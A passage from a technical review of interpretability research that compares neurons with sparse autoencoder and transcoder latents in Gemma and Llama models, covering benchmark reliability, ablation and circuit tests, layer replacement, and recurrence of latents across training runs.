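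In practice, both tests have serious problems. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, audited six SAEBench metrics. Chanin was also the first author of the original absorption study. The audit began by scoring one Gemma Scope dictionary five times, changing only the random seed. The last column below shows how far apart two single-run scores must be before the difference is unlikely to be noise:

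| Metric | Mean score | Standard deviation | Smallest reliable difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larger probing suite, one latent | 0.763 | 0.001 | 0.004 |
| Original probing test, one latent | 0.722 | 0.009 | 0.035 |
| Automated interpretability | 0.839 | 0.004 | 0.016 |
| SCR, 10 latents zeroed | 0.174 | 0.008 | 0.031 |
| SCR, 500 latents zeroed | 0.351 | 0.022 | 0.086 |
| TPP, 50 latents zeroed | 0.094 | 0.021 | 0.083 |

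For TPP with 50 latents, the smallest reliable difference is almost as large as the score itself. Averaging over several seeds would reduce the noise, but a more basic problem is that scores can fall as training progresses, as if training made a dictionary worse. Chanin trained four dictionaries on 1.5 billion tokens each and scored them repeatedly during training. SCR and TPP scores fell when the tests zeroed 500 latents, and SCR also fell for two of the four dictionaries when the test zeroed only ten.

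The audit also used artificial data from SynthSAEBench, where the true concepts are known. SCR became negatively correlated with the dictionaries' true quality when the test zeroed many latents. Chanin concludes that researchers should not use SCR or TPP to evaluate autoencoders.

The larger probing suite was the most reliable metric in the audit. It uses 113 datasets instead of the five in SAEBench's original probing test, and it sets each probe's penalty strength by cross-validation. Even this suite did not separate similar dictionaries well. In a comparison of four Matryoshka variants, each trained with three seeds, only seven of 34 measures showed a difference between variants that was clearly larger than chance. Four of the seven were reconstruction measures, two came from the larger probing suite, and one came from RAVEL.

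These results weaken Ye and colleagues' SCR comparison of neurons and dictionaries on Gemma. The gap between the autoencoder and the neurons was much larger than the noise Chanin measured, so it is probably not due to chance. But it is still weak evidence that latents are better units, because SCR can rank a less trained dictionary above a more trained one. Chanin left the absorption score out of the audit because it diagnoses one fault and doesn't measure overall quality, so the audit doesn't show whether that score is reliable.

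#### An ablation test on addition

Testing a specific behavior can avoid some of these problems. Earlier researchers had traced addition in Llama-3.1-8B to 28 neurons in layer 18. Shabalin and Piotrowski looked for latents that affect the same part of the layer's output, and found 87 in a dictionary of about 131,000.

| Units removed | Accuracy at addition |
|---|---|
| None | 94.3% |
| 28 neurons | 23.6% |
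| All 87 latents | 30.6% |
| The 63 latents most similar to neurons | 75.2% |

Both full sets are clearly important for addition, but the dictionary needed three times as many units for a slightly smaller effect. A test that allowed 28 units of each kind would have favored the neurons.

Removing the other 24 latents alone had no noticeable effect, and Shabalin and Piotrowski consider them artifacts of incomplete training. But removing them together with the other 63 lowered accuracy from 75.2% to 30.6%. This suggests that the two groups partly substitute for each other, which is a reason to ablate latents in groups as well as individually.

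### Circuits made of neurons or latents

A circuit is a small set of units that together produce a model behavior. Researchers find one with attribution, which estimates how much each unit contributed to an output, and then check it by ablation. If neurons mixed concepts too thoroughly to be useful, a circuit of neurons should need many more units than a circuit of latents.

#### Subject-verb agreement

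Arora and colleagues tested this in January 2026 with Llama 3.1 8B. The model had to continue phrases such as "The parents" with a verb in the right form ("are" instead of "is"). They used four sentence patterns, each with 300 sentence pairs for finding a circuit and 40 for testing it. They ranked the units by attribution, kept the top ones as the circuit, varying how many, and set every other unit to its average activation.

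Let $m$ be the gap between the model's scores for the correct and incorrect verb. Faithfulness measures how much of this gap remains with only the circuit $C$ intact:

$$\text{faithfulness}=\frac{m(C)-m(\varnothing)}{m(M)-m(\varnothing)},$$

where $M$ is the whole model and $\varnothing$ is the model with every unit ablated. Completeness uses the same formula with everything except the circuit left intact, so a perfect circuit scores 1 on faithfulness and 0 on completeness. For example, suppose that the gap is 5 in the whole model and 0 with everything ablated. If the circuit alone gives 4.5 and the rest of the model alone gives 0.5, faithfulness is 0.9 and completeness is 0.1.

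Some earlier comparisons treated the coordinates of the MLP layer's output as "neurons". These are not neurons in the usual sense, and the output space has no privileged basis. Circuits built from the activations inside the layer were about 100 times smaller. Circuits of autoencoder latents were somewhat smaller still when the researchers used integrated gradients for attribution.

Changing the attribution method to RelP closed the remaining gap. RelP replaces the model's nonlinear steps with linear approximations that hold for the particular input. It needs only one backward pass through the model, while the version of integrated gradients tested needed ten. With RelP, about 200 neurons gave nearly perfect faithfulness and completeness. The model has about 459,000 neurons, and the method counts each one separately at every token.

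The autoencoders had about 32,000 latents per layer, and their circuits could include the reconstruction error as an extra unit, which helps the autoencoders by letting a circuit use information that no latent represents. Neurons were also competitive with autoencoders in Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. Doubling or quadrupling an autoencoder's width would probably not have changed this, since autoencoders with 16,000 and 65,000 latents gave circuits of similar size.

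Arora and colleagues also traced how an instruction-tuned version of Llama answers questions such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" They found 257 neurons with high attribution for this question and picked out 23 with particularly meaningful descriptions, including neurons for Texas and for naming a capital. On most of 50 similar questions, changing the activation of one neuron made the model name the state instead of its capital. Because the 23 neurons were chosen by hand, the example doesn't show how easy a typical neuron in the circuit is to interpret.

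Splitting and absorption make a circuit larger, because it needs more latents to cover the same cases when "starts with S" is split across several latents or absorbed by latents for individual words. Absorption could also lower faithfulness on new examples, because the circuit may lack the latents for words that weren't in the training sentences. Polysemanticity has almost no effect on the result. A neuron that handles plural subjects and dates can be part of a small, faithful circuit for verb agreement, and the test wouldn't show that it also handles dates.

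#### Consistency and specificity

Researchers might find a polysemantic neuron's other role by ablating the circuit and testing the model on a different task. Li and Subramani (2026) did this in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, using five models and six tasks, including addition, logic problems and science questions. They compared neurons with larger components (attention heads and whole MLP layers).

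For each of 1,000 examples of a task, they took the 10% of units with the highest attribution. Units that appeared for at least half of the examples formed the task's circuit. They then made two measurements:

- Consistency is the average share of an example's units that belong to the task's circuit.
- The specificity gap is the loss of accuracy on a task from ablating its own circuit, minus the average loss from ablating the circuits of the other tasks.

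They also compared each circuit with a random set of the same size and the same mix of unit types. With attribution based on integrated gradients, the results were:

| | Consistency (median) | Specificity gap |
|---|---|---|
| Attention heads and MLP layers | 88.6% | 0.7 points |
| Neurons | 3.9% | 29.4 points |

Results with RelP were similar. The same large components appear for nearly every example, but they are important for all the tasks. Neurons are much more specific to a task, but different examples of the task mostly use different neurons.

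Li and Subramani repeated the experiment with Gemma Scope latents in Gemma-2-2B. The latents were only slightly more consistent than neurons. Their specificity gap was 28.3% of the model's original accuracy, compared with 29.7% for neurons. Ablating a latent circuit did about as much damage to its own task as ablating a neuron circuit. The comparison covers only one model, and Li and Subramani call it preliminary.

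Of the tests so far, this pair of measurements comes closest to penalizing all three faults. Splitting and absorption lower consistency, because examples that share a concept activate different latents. Polysemanticity lowers specificity when one unit is used for two of the tasks. Latents have no clear advantage over neurons on either measure.

Neither measurement identifies the fault. Two science questions may need different facts, so any fine-grained unit should show some inconsistency. The six tasks are also too few to reveal most of what a polysemantic neuron does. The researchers ablated each circuit as a whole, so a circuit could be specific to a task even if many of its neurons were not.

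### Replacing a layer with its strongest neurons

Shabalin and Piotrowski published the most detailed comparison of neurons and transcoders in October 2026. Besides the probing tests, they measured how well each replaces the original MLP layers by pruning each layer to its strongest neurons and comparing the result with open-source transcoders at a similar L0.

They used two measures. The fraction of variance unexplained is the share of the variation in the layer's output that the replacement misses. KL divergence measures how much the replacement changes the model's next-token predictions. A replacement can do well on one and badly on the other, because some errors in a layer's output hardly affect the predictions.

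Pruned neurons did badly on both measures at first. In Gemma 3 4B, their unexplained variance was above 1, which is worse than predicting the average output every time. The researchers then trained a linear correction for each layer:

$$\hat{y}=W\sum_{i\,\in\,\text{top }k}a_i\,v_i+b.$$

With the correction, the pruned neurons had a lower KL divergence than the transcoders, but their unexplained variance was still much higher. Further corrections improved the reconstruction but not the predictions. The pattern held across the models tested. Shabalin and Piotrowski infer that some of what transcoders learn improves reconstruction but is irrelevant to the model's behavior.

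The comparison of predictions is not quite equal, because the researchers trained the correction partly to reduce KL divergence, using about 160 million tokens, and gave the transcoders no such correction. A fairer test would give both the same extra training. The correction also changes the neurons, because multiplying the sum by $W$ is the same as replacing each output direction $v_i$ with $Wv_i$. The corrected units keep their original activations, but their output directions are partly learned.

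Another of their tests, which needed no correction, compared how the layer and its replacement respond to small changes in the input. On each token, the researchers kept as many neurons as there were active latents, so L0 matched exactly. In late layers of the Gemma 3 models, the neurons' responses were closer to the original layer's than the transcoders' were. In one layer, the transcoder's similarity to the original was about 0.3. The latents that closely match a single neuron reached the same figure on their own, while the remaining latents reached only about 0.05. Neurons have a built-in advantage in this test because the original response is a sum over neurons, but the result suggests that most latents without a matching neuron are a poor guide to how the layer computes its output.

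Absorption, splitting and polysemanticity need not affect any of these measures. Reconstruction was perfect in the toy example of absorption, and an intact layer of polysemantic neurons also reproduces itself perfectly. Replacement tests show whether a set of units preserves what the layer does, but they give little evidence of whether a person can name what each unit represents.

### Top activations and weaker ones

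Shabalin and Piotrowski used a sorting test to measure how clear individual units are. A language model, Claude Haiku 4.5, saw ten passages that activate one unit and ten that activate another, then decided which of the two units a new passage came from. Each comparison used 500 trials, and guessing would be right half the time.

Neurons in a late layer of Gemma 3 4B scored about as well as transcoder latents when all the passages came from the units' strongest activations. Both scored lower when the passages came from the full range of activations, but the neurons' scores fell noticeably more. One would expect this if a typical neuron has one clear meaning at its strongest activations and several others at weaker ones.

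The test is therefore sensitive to polysemanticity, as long as it includes weaker activations. It can't detect absorption, because the judge only sees passages where the unit fires. A latent for words starting with S would look just as clear if it failed to fire on "short". Splitting would hardly lower a unit's score and might even raise it, because narrow latents are easy to recognize.

The same study includes an example of a transcoder separating concepts that neurons mix. When Gemma 3 4B translates the Russian word for "red", three neurons in layer 22 are active:

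| Neuron | What activates it |
|---|---|
| 5039 | "red", "transparent" and related words |
| 7405 | Various colors and the word "color" |
| 10102 | Similar-sounding words, such as "red", "ted" and "teddy" |

None of the three represents "red" alone. The researchers trained a transcoder that had latents whose strongest activations were all on that word. One latent's output direction had a cosine similarity of 0.73 with the output direction of neuron 5039 alone, and 0.85 with a weighted sum of four neurons. The transcoder seems to have recovered a concept from a combination of neurons, but Shabalin and Piotrowski are unsure whether the original model represents such features.

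### Which latents recur when training is repeated

If a latent reflects something in the language model, training a second dictionary from a different random start should produce it again. Shabalin and Piotrowski trained pairs of transcoders for one layer of Gemma 3 4B and counted the latents whose input and output directions both had a similarity above 0.7 with a latent in the other run:

| Width | Latents that recur | Latents that match a neuron | Both |
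|---|---|---|---|
| 32,000 | 9,800 | 8,100 | 7,600 |
| 65,000 | 13,000 | 10,200 | 9,600 |
| 128,000 | 16,500 | 11,800 | 11,100 |
| 256,000 | 20,400 | 14,200 | 12,600 |
| 1 million | 22,000 | 11,500 | 10,500 |

Making the transcoder about 30 times wider only slightly more than doubled the number of recurring latents. At a million latents, about 2% recurred, or 22,000. That is close to the layer's 20,480 units, counting each neuron twice, once for each sign. At most widths, more than half of the recurring latents also matched a neuron.

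The result depends on these transcoders keeping a fixed number of latents active on each token. In a transcoder with 262,000 latents that instead gives each latent its own activation threshold, 67,000 latents recurred and only 13,000 matched a neuron. In the fixed-number design, many of the latents that don't match neurons stayed close to their random starting directions. Those latents would differ between runs with different starting directions, so part of the instability may come from incomplete training.

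Recurrence in its present form also doesn't test neurons and latents in the same way. The neurons are the same in every run because only the transcoder changes. An equivalent test for neurons would retrain the language model from a different random start and check whether the same neurons appeared. A dictionary's score would fall if splitting divided a concept differently in the two runs, or if absorption led different specific latents to take over from a general one. The test would not lower neurons' scores for being polysemantic.

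### Splitting and absorption in these transcoders

Shabalin and Piotrowski remark that splitting and absorption do not appear in their transcoders by default, although some of their modified training methods can cause them. If this is true of transcoders in general, the main objection to latents when comparing them with neurons would apply mostly to autoencoders.

The evidence in the paper is too indirect to establish that. The paper reports no first-letter scores, and it notes that it uses "absorption" in a different sense, to mean the probability that a latent's most similar neuron is strongly active when the latent fires.

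Its evidence on splitting comes from counting the latents that match each neuron, so it would miss a concept split among latents that match no neuron. In one Gemma 3 4B layer, the typical neuron with any matching latents had two, usually one for each sign, so the transcoder had seldom divided a neuron into many parts. In another layer, however, two latents matched the same sign of a neuron that tracks position within a line of text, and they peaked at slightly different positions.

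Latents that match a neuron fire only about a third as often as the neuron, on a subset of the same contexts. Absorption could explain this, if more specific latents have taken over some of the cases. The transcoder may also have a higher threshold and ignore the neuron's weak activations, or it may have removed some of a polysemantic neuron's unrelated meanings, which would be an improvement.

Testing on labelled words could distinguish these explanations. If a neuron fires on S-words and dates and its matching latent fires only on S-words, the latent is more precise. If the latent also fails to fire on "short" while the neuron fires on it strongly, and ablation shows that a latent for "short" provides the first-letter information instead, the transcoder has introduced absorption. Comparing such pairs would be well controlled because the neuron and the latent have similar input and output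 directions and differ mainly in when they fire.
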